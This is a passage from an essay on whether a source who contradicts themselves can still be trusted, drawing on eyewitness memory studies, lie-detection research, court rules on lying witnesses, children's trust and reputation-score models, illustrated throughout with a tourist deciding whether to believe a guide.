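Part of the explanation is that contradictions were rare. They made up 3.4% of the details in the police students' second accounts, or about four details out of 124. If those four had been as accurate as the consistent ones, the average witness would have got two more details right and raised overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. A witness could contradict himself twice as often as another witness and still be almost as accurate overall, if his other statements were no less accurate.

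Witnesses who contradict themselves will be no less reliable about the rest if their errors are independent, because a mistake about the beard is then no reason to expect one about the gun. But if a witness may have been drunk, a mistake about the beard makes other mistakes more likely.

The robbery experiment of 1999 included a test of this. The researchers divided each witness's testimony into five dimensions:

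- what the offender looked like
- what the offender did
- what the bystanders looked like
- what the bystanders did
- objects at the scene

Neither consistency nor accuracy on one dimension predicted accuracy on the others, and later experiments produced the same result. The usual explanation is that people take in and remember the parts of a complicated event almost separately. A witness who stares at a robber's gun may describe it very well but have hardly seen the robber's face. In the model of the careful and the careless guide, the correlation between subjects would then be close to zero, so a contradiction on one subject would reduce trust almost only on that subject.

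One reason for caution about this result is that an accuracy score based on a few statements depends heavily on luck. If witnesses' true accuracy averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of five points, and each witness was equally accurate on every dimension, scores based on ten statements per dimension would still correlate at only about 0.17 between any two dimensions. An experiment could therefore easily miss a general difference between good and bad witnesses. By the same arithmetic, such a difference would probably be small among people like these, and someone judging their statements would lose little by ignoring it.

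### Willingness to guess

Two experiments at the University of Illinois, published in 2016, support a less forgiving view of inconsistent witnesses. The theory behind them assumes that people remember something when the cues around them match those present when they first took it in. These cues, which include the wording of a question, the room and the person's mood, change from one occasion to the next. A memory that comes back on two occasions despite such changes is therefore more likely to be accurate than one that comes back only once. It should make no difference whether that one occasion was the first or the second.

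So far this fits well with near-independence, whose defenders also explain new details by changes in cues. But in the Illinois theory, people also differ in how sure they must be before they report a memory. Someone with a low threshold reports many doubtful memories, which are often wrong and tend to appear in some accounts but not others. An inconsistent person should therefore be less accurate even about the things he says every time, because his low threshold affects everything he reports.

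In the first experiment, 77 students looked at 60 pictures of simple objects. In the second, 150 students studied 40 objects on a table for five minutes. Both groups then listed everything they could remember in repeated tests a few minutes apart. The researchers chose lists because they are easier to score than stories. For example, if a witness mentions trousers on Monday and jeans on Tuesday, it is unclear whether he has repeated himself or added something.

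New and dropped items were equally accurate, and both were less accurate than consistent ones, as the theory predicts. Students who were more inconsistent also made more errors among the items they listed both times. The correlation was 0.76 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second, but fell to 0.30 and 0.23 when the researchers removed the most extreme students. Much of the original relationship came from a few students who were both very inconsistent and very inaccurate. The correlations for the remaining students are within the range that earlier researchers found with filmed crimes and described as weak.

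The list experiments also measured a different kind of inconsistency. Students could list the scissors or leave them out, but they couldn't contradict themselves about them, so the only inconsistencies were new and dropped items. In experiments with films, that kind of inconsistency doesn't seem to indicate inaccuracy. Krix and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the number of new details and inaccuracy, and Gilbert (2004), in a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper, found no significant correlation either.

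A low threshold for answering could still explain why contradictions predicted errors in the police students' accounts. Someone who guesses the thief's hair colour may write "blond" one week and "brown" the next, and he probably guesses about other things too. (Krix and colleagues had told everyone not to guess, but people differ in what they count as guessing.) If this explanation is right, a witness's memories of the beard and the gun may fail separately, but his readiness to guess affects his answers about both. The visitor should then worry more about a contradiction from a guide who answers every question immediately than from one who sometimes says that she doesn't know.

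### What the witnesses had in common

These experiments probably understate how much a witness's errors cluster in ordinary life. Participants all watch the same film in the same light from about the same distance. At a real robbery, one witness may be standing next to the till while another is across the street without his glasses. A bad view makes a witness less reliable about the face, the gun and the bystanders alike, and the experiments remove that cause of error by giving everyone a good view.

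Laboratory studies also remove shared sources of false information. Krix and colleagues seated the police students separately, told them not to discuss the film and stayed in the room to stop any conversation. Real witnesses talk to one another and read about the crime in the newspaper. A witness who takes three wrong details from one article makes three errors with one cause, just as the guide would by relying on an old leaflet. The near-independence of errors in the laboratory is therefore good evidence about memory, but hardly any evidence about people who got their facts from somewhere else.

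The longest delay was two weeks, whereas witnesses may testify months or years after the event. Studies of real memories over longer periods suggest that accounts change a great deal without many contradictions. In *Fade In, Fade Out*, people recalled events from their own lives in two sessions, and only 43% of the details in the second had also appeared in the first. Most of the change came from new and dropped details. Holocaust survivors who described their imprisonment in the 1940s and again in the 1980s were mostly consistent about the central events, but less so about details such as dates. The researchers had no film of these events, so they could seldom tell which version was right.

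### Liars and prepared stories

All these witnesses were trying to tell the truth. A liar's errors are much less independent of each other, because they serve one purpose. Someone who claims to have had lunch at a restaurant he never visited must also invent the table, the waiter and the food. If a contradiction about the waiter showed that he was lying, a listener would have good reason to doubt the rest of his account of the lunch.

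Contradictions are a poor way to tell whether a witness is lying. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines the results of 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It reports the gap between the average consistency of liars and truth-tellers as *g*, measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The last column below converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, assuming that consistency follows a bell curve in each group. If the groups did not differ, that chance would be 50%.

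| What the researchers compared | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by one person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The comparison of how consistent liars and truth-tellers are is inconclusive for groups. For two statements by one person, the data are almost ten times as likely if liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent as if they differ. Within single statements, the difference between them is small and fragile, and comes mainly from a few contradictions.

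Liars can be consistent because they prepare a story and repeat it, while truth-tellers recall the event anew each time and remember it a little differently. In one experiment, some students ran errands in a campus bookshop and others only pretended they had. Before the interview, each student spent five minutes in a waiting room with a book of cartoons to rate. The liars rated fewer cartoons and were more likely to say they had rehearsed. In another experiment, six pairs of people who had invented a trip to the zoo agreed with each other more than six pairs who had really gone.

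An unexpected question can make a prepared story inconsistent. When interviewers asked pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together who had finished eating first, or where the nearest diners had sat, the liars contradicted each other more often than the truth-tellers did. In a related experiment, people reported the layout of a room twice, either using the same method both times or once in words and once in a drawing. Truth-tellers were highly consistent whether or not the method changed, but liars were much more consistent when they could use the same method twice.

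Interview techniques meant to make liars contradict themselves don't always work. In *The devil is in the detail*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues let 160 people choose between watching a nature documentary, which they would describe truthfully, and stealing a USB stick, which they would lie about. Each gave two accounts with a short break between them. Asking for the second account in reverse order or bringing in a new interviewer did little to make the liars inconsistent. If anything, they were slightly more consistent than the truth-tellers, who kept adding new details.

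Direct contradictions are scarce in many experiments on lying, especially when people just retell their story. Hudson and colleagues left them out of their analysis for that reason. In one study, researchers interviewed people three times over 11 days and found no direct contradictions in the statements they coded, from liars or truth-tellers. The finding that liars are as consistent as truth-tellers is therefore weaker evidence about a guide who gives opposite answers to the same question. Liars contradicted themselves more often than truth-tellers when asked unexpected questions, and the few contradictions found within single statements are weak evidence of the same pattern.

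People who hear the same account may disagree about whether it is consistent. In an experiment reported in *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020), people watched three interviews with the same suspect and judged whether he was lying. Of the 78 who based their judgement on consistency, 38 thought his statements were consistent and 40 thought they were not.

The liars in these experiments were mostly students who lied because a researcher had told them to, with little to lose if they failed. A frightened suspect might contradict himself more, or prepare more thoroughly. The same caution applies to the much larger difference researchers find when they compare statements with outside evidence, though the likely cause there is simply that a liar doesn't know what the interviewer knows.

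In one experiment, guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, while innocent ones only moved the briefcase to look for a film. When the interviewer began by mentioning fingerprints on the briefcase, the thieves could make their stories fit, and they contradicted the evidence no more than the innocent did. When the interviewer mentioned the fingerprints only after hearing the story, the thieves contradicted the evidence much more. Police recruits trained to hold back evidence this way correctly distinguished liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. A visitor who suspects that the guide is lying about the museum should likewise let her finish before he mentions the notice on the door.

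## How courts, jurors and children treat inconsistent speakers

A lawyer who has caught a witness in one falsehood usually wants the jury to disbelieve the rest of the testimony too. An old Latin maxim supports this view, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). Read literally, the maxim goes much further than the memory experiments justify, since a witness's contradictions predict little about his other statements. Most courts have stopped reading it literally, but they still disagree about what should replace it.

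### From a binding rule to a permission

Seventeenth-century English courts required jurors who found that a witness had sworn falsely about one thing to disregard everything else he said. In 1809 Lord Ellenborough, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected this as a categorical rule.

Some American judges continued to defend the mandatory rule. One of their arguments relied on the old ban on testimony by convicted perjurers, which kept juries from hearing these witnesses even though they might have believed them. The judges argued that a witness whose perjury comes out during the trial is in much the same position, so jurors should disregard him too. This argument is about what the law should accept as testimony, and it gives no reason to think that the rest of what the witness said is false.

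According to *State v. Williams*, an 1855 murder case in the North Carolina Supreme Court, jurors should use their own judgement in applying the maxim, and a judge may not use it to withdraw a witness's evidence from them. The summary printed with the case also states the opposite view, that the judge should tell jurors to disregard a wilful perjurer altogether, so the matter was hardly settled. In *Commonwealth v. Billings*, an 1867 Massachusetts decision, Bigelow denied that the maxim was an "absolute and inflexible rule of law", even for a witness who had deliberately lied about something material.

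Judges also narrowed the maxim to deliberate lies. In *Childs v. State* (1884), the defendant wanted jurors to be told that they could disregard all of Bill Redus's evidence if he had said something false about a conversation at the church. The Alabama Supreme Court found the request incomplete because Redus might have been mistaken, and a mistake would not justify disregarding everything else he said. The Illinois Supreme Court had made the same distinction in 1871, saying that the discredit of a witness "depends upon his motive". It recommended charity towards mistakes, but allowed jurors to reject a wilful liar's uncorroborated testimony.

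With this restriction the maxim is much easier to defend. A liar is likely to lie only where he has a motive, but in a trial that motive can apply to nearly every question. A witness who lies to protect a friend is answering questions that lawyers chose because the answers might convict or clear the friend. Even so, he will probably tell the truth about where he lives, what day it was, and anything else the other side can easily check.

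A contradiction alone does not show that anyone lied, so the maxim should not apply to it. Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence the Florida judge used in the jewellery case, rejected the maxim in every form. He called it "primitive psychology" and "an absolutely false maxim of life", and Posner (2007) quotes both remarks with approval in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*.

Some American courts still tell jurors that they may reject all of a witness's testimony because of one lie. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal criminal trials in the western states, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately testified untruthfully about something important "may choose not to believe anything that witness said". They may also accept the parts they think are true. Jurors could do either without the instruction, so its main effect is probably to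 suggest total disbelief, with a judge's authority, to people who hadn't thought of it. In a separate passage on innocent inconsistency, the judge reminds jurors that people often forget things and warns them not to decide that testimony is untrue just because it differs from other testimony.

### Believing part of what a witness says

California's jury instruction on witnesses in criminal trials, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 226. Witnesses* (2025), allows jurors to believe "all, part, or none" of a witness's testimony. They may consider whether it is inconsistent with the witness's earlier statements, among many other factors, such as how well the witness could see, whether he is biased and whether anyone promised him leniency. They should not automatically reject testimony because of inconsistencies, but should consider whether the differences are important.

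Under an optional paragraph, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately lied about something significant "should consider not believing anything that witness says", or they may accept what they think is true and ignore the rest. "Should consider" is slightly stronger than the federal "may choose". California judges must explain the relevant credibility factors even if neither side asks, but they have no such duty to bring up inconsistencies or lying witnesses.

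Another optional paragraph covers a witness who claims to have forgotten. If jurors don't believe him, they may treat the claim as inconsistent with what he said earlier on the subject. Unlike the honest omissions in the memory experiments, a false claim of forgetting lets the witness avoid his earlier statement without withdrawing it, and leaves the jurors with nothing to question him about.

Under this instruction, the visitor could stop believing the guide about the museum and still believe her about the bus. If he decided that she had lied for the café's commission, he would have to consider rejecting everything she had said, but he would not have to do so. However, the instruction gives him no method for identifying "the part that you think is true", which is what he was hoping someone would help him with.

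The equivalent instruction for civil trials, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 107. Witnesses*, omits the word "deliberately". It says jurors may disbelieve everything a witness says if the witness "did not tell the truth about something important". Most people would probably take that phrase to mean lying, but a juror could apply it to an honest witness with a poor memory. The Alabama court objected to this gap in 1884.

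### Asylum claims after 2005

Asylum seekers in the United States must prove that they are refugees, often with little evidence beyond their own account. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1158. Asylum*, an applicant's testimony can be enough without corroboration, but only if the decision-maker finds it credible, persuasive and specific. An applicant whom the decision-maker disbelieves may therefore have no other way to prove the claim.

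The REAL ID Act of 2005 set the present rule on credibility, which covers applications made on or after 11 May of that year. A judge may rely on any inconsistency, inaccuracy or falsehood "without regard to whether" it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". The applicant starts with no presumption of credibility, so Burge's default does not apply in this setting. (She does get a rebuttable presumption on appeal if the judge never explicitly found her not credible.)

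Judges have some reason to consider side issues. Someone who invents a story of persecution will prepare the central events carefully, and the experiments with unexpected questions suggest that invented stories are inconsistent on peripheral details. But honest memories are also unreliable on such details, as with the dates in the Holocaust survivors' accounts. We would expect many truthful refugees to get a date wrong, so a wrong date does little to distinguish them from liars.

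Courts disagree about how far the Act goes. The federal appeals court in Boston said in 2007 that it revived *falsus in uno*. Posner doubts this, because the Act tells judges to consider "the totality of the circumstances, and all relevant factors". On his reading, a judge may count a peripheral error as one factor, but may not reject otherwise persuasive testimony because of a misspelling on the application form.

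More recent cases show how much can depend on side issues. In a 2023 Third Circuit case, a man named Ahmmed said he had suffered political violence in Bangladesh three times. The immigration judge disbelieved him because of five inconsistencies and two omissions. None directly concerned the three attacks, though many related to other central parts of his application, and one set concerned the events around his brother's death. In a 2025 Second Circuit case, an applicant named Singh complained that the authorities had disbelieved him solely because his testimony conflicted with what he had said in a border interview. He admitted the conflict but argued that nobody had properly assessed whether the interview was reliable. The court had once required officials to consider a list of factors before relying on a border interview, but the Board of Immigration Appeals has since held that the Act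 replaced that test with the general one.

Singh's complaint is reasonable in principle, because the apparent contradiction depends on an interviewer's notes. If the notes are wrong, the applicant may never have contradicted himself.

### Henry Kadia's hearing

Posner's opinion, also cited as *Kadia v. Gonzales*, goes through one such set of inconsistencies in detail. Henry Kadia belonged to Cameroon's English-speaking minority. He testified that he had been arrested, beaten and otherwise tortured many times for supporting parties that sought the peaceful secession of the country's south. An immigration judge compared his testimony with his earlier written statement and the documents he had supplied, and disbelieved him. The Board of Immigration Appeals agreed with the judge.

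| What troubled the immigration judge | Posner's response |
|---|---|
| Kadia testified to an arrest on 8 January 2000 over a demonstration he had not joined, but had written of an arrest on 28 January for joining one three days earlier | An innocent slip about events more than four years old |
| He testified that he was released after signing a promise not to demonstrate, but had written that he was released "on condition" | The promise was the condition |
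| A human rights worker was "Coordinator" in a letter and "Deponent Coordinator" in an affidavit | A deponent is someone who makes an affidavit |
| The affidavit and Kadia's own statement both had "die heart" for "diehard", which suggested forgery | The spelling is common in Cameroon |

Only the arrest dates seem to conflict. The other items no longer look like contradictions once the hearer knows what the words mean, which the immigration judge apparently never checked.

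The most serious charge concerned something Kadia had left out. He had written that during one detention his captors poured burning rubber on his back. At the hearing the judge asked whether they had just punched or kicked him, Kadia described blows to his feet, and the judge moved on to another subject. The judge later held it against him that he hadn't mentioned the rubber. Kadia had no lawyer to ask him about it. Posner thought a witness was unlikely to interrupt a judge to answer a question nobody had asked, and ordered a new hearing.

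The immigration judge had concluded that Kadia's testimony was either exaggerated or completely untrue, and saw no need to decide which. Posner called the difference "vital". If the authorities had arrested Kadia three times rather than six, and had beaten him but not burned him, he could still have good reason to fear going back. So the main claim might be true even if the applicant lied about something important. An applicant trying to strengthen his case has a motive to inflate the number of arrests. That is a reason to doubt the number and a weaker reason to doubt that he was arrested at all, though someone inventing the whole story would have the same motive.

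Posner objected that the immigration judge had treated material lies, innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations alike, and so had in effect applied *falsus in uno*. He observed that witnesses constantly misspeak and exaggerate, and that if every such lapse justified disbelieving all their testimony, few trials would reach a judgment. He did not find that Kadia was telling the truth, and he mentioned further inconsistencies and anomalies that might have justified concluding that Kadia had made everything up.

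On his account, the test should be whether a slip shows "that the witness is a liar or his memory completely unreliable", whether or not it concerns the core of the story. This seems right, and it fits the argument about undercutting defeaters. A slip on a side issue can be damaging if it exposes a forged document, while a slip on a central issue may only show that the witness's memory has faded over four years. If so, the REAL ID Act, which did not govern Kadia's case because he applied before it took effect, was not wrong to drop the question of whether an inconsistency goes to the heart of the claim, though there is a danger that judges will not replace that question with another test.

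### The English direction on lies

English criminal courts worry that jurors who catch a defendant lying may stop believing him and also take the lie as proof that he committed the crime. The standard warning against this comes from *R v Lucas* (1981). According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Richard Dean BARNETT*, the trial judge in *Lucas* had told jurors that lies the defendant told in the witness box could corroborate an accomplice's evidence, and the appeal judges quashed the conviction.

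The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a handbook for judges, sets out the modern warning. Before jurors may use a lie against a defendant, they must be sure that:

- the defendant admits it, or other evidence shows it, to be a deliberate untruth and not confusion or a mistake
- it relates to a significant issue
- the defendant did not tell it for some reason that doesn't point to guilt, such as panic or a wish to protect someone else

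They must ignore the lie unless they are sure of all of these. If they are, the lie may lend some support to the prosecution's case, but it "can never by itself prove guilt".

A contradiction alone does not meet the first condition. Barnett gave three accounts of how he came to have a stolen picture, on arrest, in interview and at trial. The prosecution called them "totally inconsistent" and argued that he must have known the picture was stolen. At least two of three incompatible accounts are false, but that alone doesn't establish whether he was lying or confused, or what he was hiding if he lied. He appealed because the judge had not given the Lucas warning.

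The Judicial College also describes a mistake jurors can make when they have to choose between an accuser and a defendant. If they believe the accuser, they must conclude that the defendant lied when he denied the accusation. They cannot use his lie as a further reason to believe the accuser, because they inferred the lie from her evidence. The visitor could make the same mistake. If his only reason for thinking the guide lied about the museum is that a shopkeeper told him so, her supposed lie gives him no further reason to believe the shopkeeper.

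Judges sometimes adapt the warning for witnesses who are not on trial. Jurors must then decide how far to believe the witness, and the judge may remind them that the witness could have lied for innocent reasons. English family courts also use the idea. Local Government Lawyer reports that one judge relied on a formula that people lie out of shame, panic, fear or misplaced loyalty, and that a lie about one thing does not mean they have lied about everything. On appeal, Lady Justice Macur found this formula incomplete. It rules out one conclusion but does not explain how and when lost credibility should count. She went back to the full criminal direction, including its conditions.

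Even when a judge gives a full direction, a defendant can argue that it left out an innocent reason for lying. Mountford Chambers describes a 2025 appeal by a man who had lied to the police about making explosives. He complained that the judge had not told the jury he might have lied out of guilt or shame over less serious behaviour.

These rules differ partly because they place the risk of a mistake on different people. An English jury must be sure before it convicts, so judges limit what it can infer from a defendant's lies. An asylum applicant has to prove her case, so doubt about her account counts against her. The same contradiction can therefore hurt a speaker's case more in an immigration court than in a criminal one, even when it is no better evidence of unreliability.

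### What jurors and lawyers make of contradictions

Outside the rules, people take inconsistency very seriously. Psychologists have asked members of the public, police officers, lawyers and judges which signs suggest that an eyewitness is inaccurate. The options included low confidence, exaggeration, telling events out of order and contradicting an earlier statement. Inconsistency ranked first every time, though respondents may still have considered it a weak sign.

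In mock-trial studies such as Berman and Cutler (1996), participants watch or read a simulated trial and typically find witnesses who contradict their earlier statements less credible than those who are consistent. Some loss of credibility is reasonable, since contradictory statements are usually weak evidence. But an overall rating of a witness doesn't show whether participants doubt only those statements or the rest of the testimony too. To measure overreaction, researchers would have to ask participants about each of the witness's other statements and compare the answers with how often such statements are true.

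Trial lawyers act as if jurors will generalise from one inconsistency. In a 1991 handbook on advocacy, Glissan writes that a true inconsistency can "effectively destroy a witness", and sometimes a whole case, and recommends using one "if you can manufacture" it. A lawyer can do this by asking narrower questions at trial than the police asked, much as Kadia's judge did. Jurors may then blame the witness's memory for a discrepancy that the questions created.

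### Young children

Even young children are wary of people who contradict themselves. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that children under about eight often give inconsistent explanations, such as that a candle sinks because it is round and a ball floats because it is round. Doebel, Rowell and Koenig (2016) wondered whether children are better at noticing other people's contradictions, and tested 194 children aged three to five in two experiments.

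Jarrett (2016), in *Even a four-year-old can tell when you're contradicting yourself*, describes the first experiment, in which 74 children watched videos of a woman asking two other women simple questions. One contradicted herself in every answer, for example by saying that the ball she saw was the biggest ever and the smallest ever. The other said that her ball was the biggest ever and the softest ever. When the researchers asked which woman did not make sense, four- and five-year-olds generally chose correctly, but three-year-olds did not.

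The second experiment tested four- and five-year-olds with books as well as people. The researcher showed the children two books and told them what each one said. Again, one of the two contradicted itself. Five-year-olds noticed contradictions in both books and people, while four-year-olds noticed them only in people. Young children may be warier in conversation, or they may trust books more. Children who did better on tests of memory and mental control also caught more contradictions, which makes sense because a listener has to hold both claims in mind to see that they conflict.

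The distrust also carried over to new claims. In the first experiment, five-year-olds preferred to ask the consistent woman what an unfamiliar word meant, though her earlier answers had been about things like balls. The children had far better grounds for distrust than the visitor has. The inconsistent woman contradicted herself every time, within a single sentence, so a child could reasonably doubt that she was making sense at all. The children were also choosing between two speakers, and even a slight doubt about one is reason enough to ask the other. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they would have refused to learn the word from the inconsistent woman if she had been the only person there.

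In *Why Does Rain Fall?*, Corriveau and Kurkul studied how far this kind of wariness spreads, using circular explanations instead of contradictions. In their first experiment, an experimenter showed 33 children, aged three or five, pictures of two girls and told them how each girl explained familiar things. One girl gave informative explanations, such as that rain falls when clouds hold too much water. The other gave circular ones, such as that it rains because water falls from the sky. The girls then gave different but equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects, and different made-up names for other unfamiliar objects. For example, one called a citrus juicer a "foppick" and the other called it a "tillen".

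Children of both ages chose the better explainer's new explanations about 2.5 times out of four, where guessing would give two. For names, the five-year-olds chose hers 2.9 times out of four and the three-year-olds only 1.9 times. Apparently the five-year-olds, but not the three-year-olds, had come to doubt the other girl's word meanings as well as her explanations. In a second experiment, with shorter explanations and 32 different children, the five-year-olds averaged 2.8 for names and the three-year-olds 2.3. Again, only the five-year-olds did better than chance, but the gap between the ages was too small to be conclusive.

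In both experiments, the three-year-olds were at chance when the researchers asked which girl had been better at explaining, so their answers are weak evidence of a subtle view of expertise. They may just have lost track of who said what. The five-year-olds' wider distrust is harder to assess. Someone who explains rain badly may still know what a juicer is called, and a circular explanation isn't false. But the children had to choose one of the girls and knew nothing else about either.

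According to *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant*, children sometimes act on what a previously inaccurate person tells them, and researchers have mostly attributed this to mental limits, such as difficulty suppressing the normal habit of believing people. The paper adds a social explanation, which is that children may have aims other than getting the facts right. For instance, a child might go along with an unreliable aunt's name for a toy because she wants to keep playing with her aunt.

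## When repeated contradiction justifies blacklisting

Once the guide has contradicted herself twice, the visitor can decide separately whether to believe what she says next, whether to act on it, and whether to ask her anything more. Someone might pack an umbrella because of a forecast he doesn't believe, since carrying it is much less trouble than getting soaked. He might also ask for an opinion he wouldn't act on by itself, to compare it with other people's. The visitor may therefore have good reason to disbelieve the guide but not to blacklist her.

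### When to act on a doubtful claim

Whether to act on a claim depends on the stakes and on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose acting gains *b* if the claim is true and loses *c* if it is false, and the claim has probability *p*. The expected gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The last bus to the station leaves at either seven or eight, and the visitor thinks the two equally likely until the guide says eight. If he relies on her and she is right, he gets another hour in town, which he values at 1. If she is wrong, he has to take a taxi, which costs him 3. He should rely on her only if the probability that she is right exceeds 0.75. Because he started at 50% for each time, that probability equals her expected reliability, which was calculated earlier for a guide who may be careful or careless.

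| Contradictions so far | Probability that the bus leaves at eight | Expected gain from relying on her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.880 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.647 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.610 | −0.56 |

He should still rely on her after one contradiction, though only just, and he should stop after two. The answer depends on the stakes. If the taxi cost him 9, the threshold would be 0.9, and he shouldn't rely on her even before she contradicted herself. If he stood to lose only as much as he might gain, the threshold would be 0.5, and he should rely on her after any number of contradictions, because even a careless guide is right 60% of the time.

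### Why a poor source may still be worth asking

After two contradictions the guide is still right more than half the time, so the visitor can still use what she says. Suppose a shopkeeper who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, also says that the bus leaves at eight. Neither person's word alone reaches the threshold, but together they raise the probability to 81%, so the visitor can stay for the extra hour.

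If the visitor has already heard the shopkeeper, there is a 45.3% chance that the guide will correctly agree with the shopkeeper and a 10.6% chance that she will wrongly agree. Asking her is therefore worth 0.453 × 1 − 0.106 × 3 ≈ 0.14, or about a seventh of the value of the extra hour. If finding and questioning her would take more than that, it isn't worthwhile.

The first guide's answer stops being useful when he can ask someone better. Suppose a second guide, with no known contradictions, is right 88% of the time. If she says eight and the first guide says seven, the probability of eight is still 80%, so he stays. If she says seven, he leaves at seven whatever the first guide says. Since the first guide's answer can't change what he does, even a minute spent asking for it is wasted.

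Low reliability alone never justifies refusing to listen to a source. A hearer who gives each answer its proper weight cannot expect to do worse by hearing it, because he can always ignore it. Refusing is justified only if consulting the source takes more time, effort or money than it is worth, or if he is likely to give its answers the wrong weight and be misled.

### How exclusion stops the evidence

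Suppose the visitor keeps talking to the guide after her second contradiction. He asks her three new questions, twice each, and she answers each one the same way both times. If she works out each answer afresh, the chance that she is careful rises from 0.14 to 0.45, and her expected reliability rises from 0.647 to 0.758, slightly above the threshold for the bus. If he blacklists her, he never asks these questions, so he can't find out whether she is among the roughly one in seven guides with her record who are careful.

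(If she mostly repeats her earlier answers, as in the example where she did so nine times out of ten, he would need 40 consistent pairs. He would do better to check her statements against the facts, since four that turn out to be true are enough.)

The same thing happens with people's impressions of each other. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, points out that people see less of those they dislike, so a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two have to keep meeting. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell calls the general pattern the *hot stove effect*. People who return to what looks good and avoid what looks bad will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. If they sample the bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it, the bias is weaker but remains.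 Online reviews are an example, because customers who avoid a poorly reviewed product don't write new reviews that might have raised its score.

A simulation shows how large the effect can be. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service on which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. In the simulation, agents chose partners, received right or wrong answers and submitted ratings. Some agents always gave wrong answers, and Chard and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the ratings exposed these liars. The score is 1 when the system flags every liar and no other agent.

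| How agents chose a partner | F1 score for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the partner's score | 0.94 |
| Only partners above a fixed level of score and confidence | 0.07 |

With the fixed cut-off, agents stopped sending requests to low-rated partners, so they collected no more evidence about them and left liars undetected. The visitor has a different worry, that he has condemned a careful guide, but that error would also come from not collecting more evidence. In the middle row, agents who used doubtful partners rarely, instead of never, learned nearly as much as those who chose at random, which suggests a compromise.

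### Probation, spot checks and fading scores

The visitor can stop relying on the guide without losing the chance to learn about her. He can put her on *probation*, still listening to her but acting on her word only if someone else confirms it. He can make *spot checks* by asking her things he already knows or can easily look up. He should choose questions that a careless guide would often get wrong. If he suspects her of lying, they should also look like ordinary questions, or she will tell the truth only when he is checking. Or he can set an *expiry* date on his distrust. If she had a fever, for example, he can ignore her until Thursday and then start again.

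Reputation scores discount old ratings as part of the calculation. Many derive from the score that Jøsang and Ismail (2002) designed for online trade in *The Beta Reputation System*. A seller with *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones scores (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), so a newcomer gets 0.5, and a seller with seven good ratings and one bad one gets 0.8. Because sellers may change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all older ratings by a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1 whenever a new one arrives.

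That doesn't help anyone on a blacklist, because nobody is submitting new ratings. The old ones keep their weight and the score stays where it was. Chard and colleagues avoid the problem by making ratings fade with time instead. If the half-life is *h* days and no new ratings arrive for *t* days, the score (before a correction for small samples) is

(*r* · 2^(−*t*/*h*) + 1) / ((*r* + *s*) · 2^(−*t*/*h*) + 2).

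Cairn uses a half-life of three days for ratings. A source with two good ratings and eight bad ones starts at 0.25, rises to 0.33 after six days, and reaches 0.43 after twelve. Its score approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, because the bad ratings always outnumber the good ones. A hearer who consults only sources with scores of at least 0.5 will therefore never readmit it. Letting ratings fade works only if the hearer sometimes tries low-scoring sources again. In the simulation, agents did this by choosing partners with probability proportional to their scores. A bad partner received few requests while its ratings faded, then received more, gave more wrong answers, and saw its score fall again.

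The correction for small samples pulls a score towards 0.5 when little evidence supports it. One completely negative rating lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

The right half-life depends on how quickly sources change. Three days may suit software that its owners keep altering, but is much too short for a guide's memory for dates. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) similarly notes that publications stay current for minutes on some social networks and for years in science. It also warns that a cheat can exploit forgetting by building up a good name, using it to commit a fraud, and waiting to begin again. Catching this requires keeping the whole record and comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour.

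### Distrust that feeds on the hearer's own mistakes

So far the visitor has marked the guide down only for contradicting herself. People also mark a source down for contradicting *them*, so their own mistakes can make them distrust someone who is right. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) used a model by the philosopher Olsson to simulate hearers who do this. When a source makes a claim, the hearer adjusts his belief according to how far he trusts the source, and his trust according to how well the claim fits what he already believed.

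Suppose the museum is open today, but the visitor is 90% sure it is closed. His trust in the guide averages 0.67, as it did for hearers at the start of the simulations. She tells him three times that the museum is open. The table shows how his belief and trust change under Olsson's equations. The last column shows the results for a hearer who also tracks how his belief and his trust depend on each other.

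| Times she has said "open" | His belief that it is open | His trust in her | Belief of the hearer who tracks both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.67 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.47 | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.41 | 31% |

After the second report his trust is below 0.5, which in this model means he expects her to be wrong more often than right. Her third true report therefore makes him *less* confident that the museum is open. The other hearer remembers that his only reason for distrusting her is a belief which her reports have been weakening, so he becomes steadily more confident.

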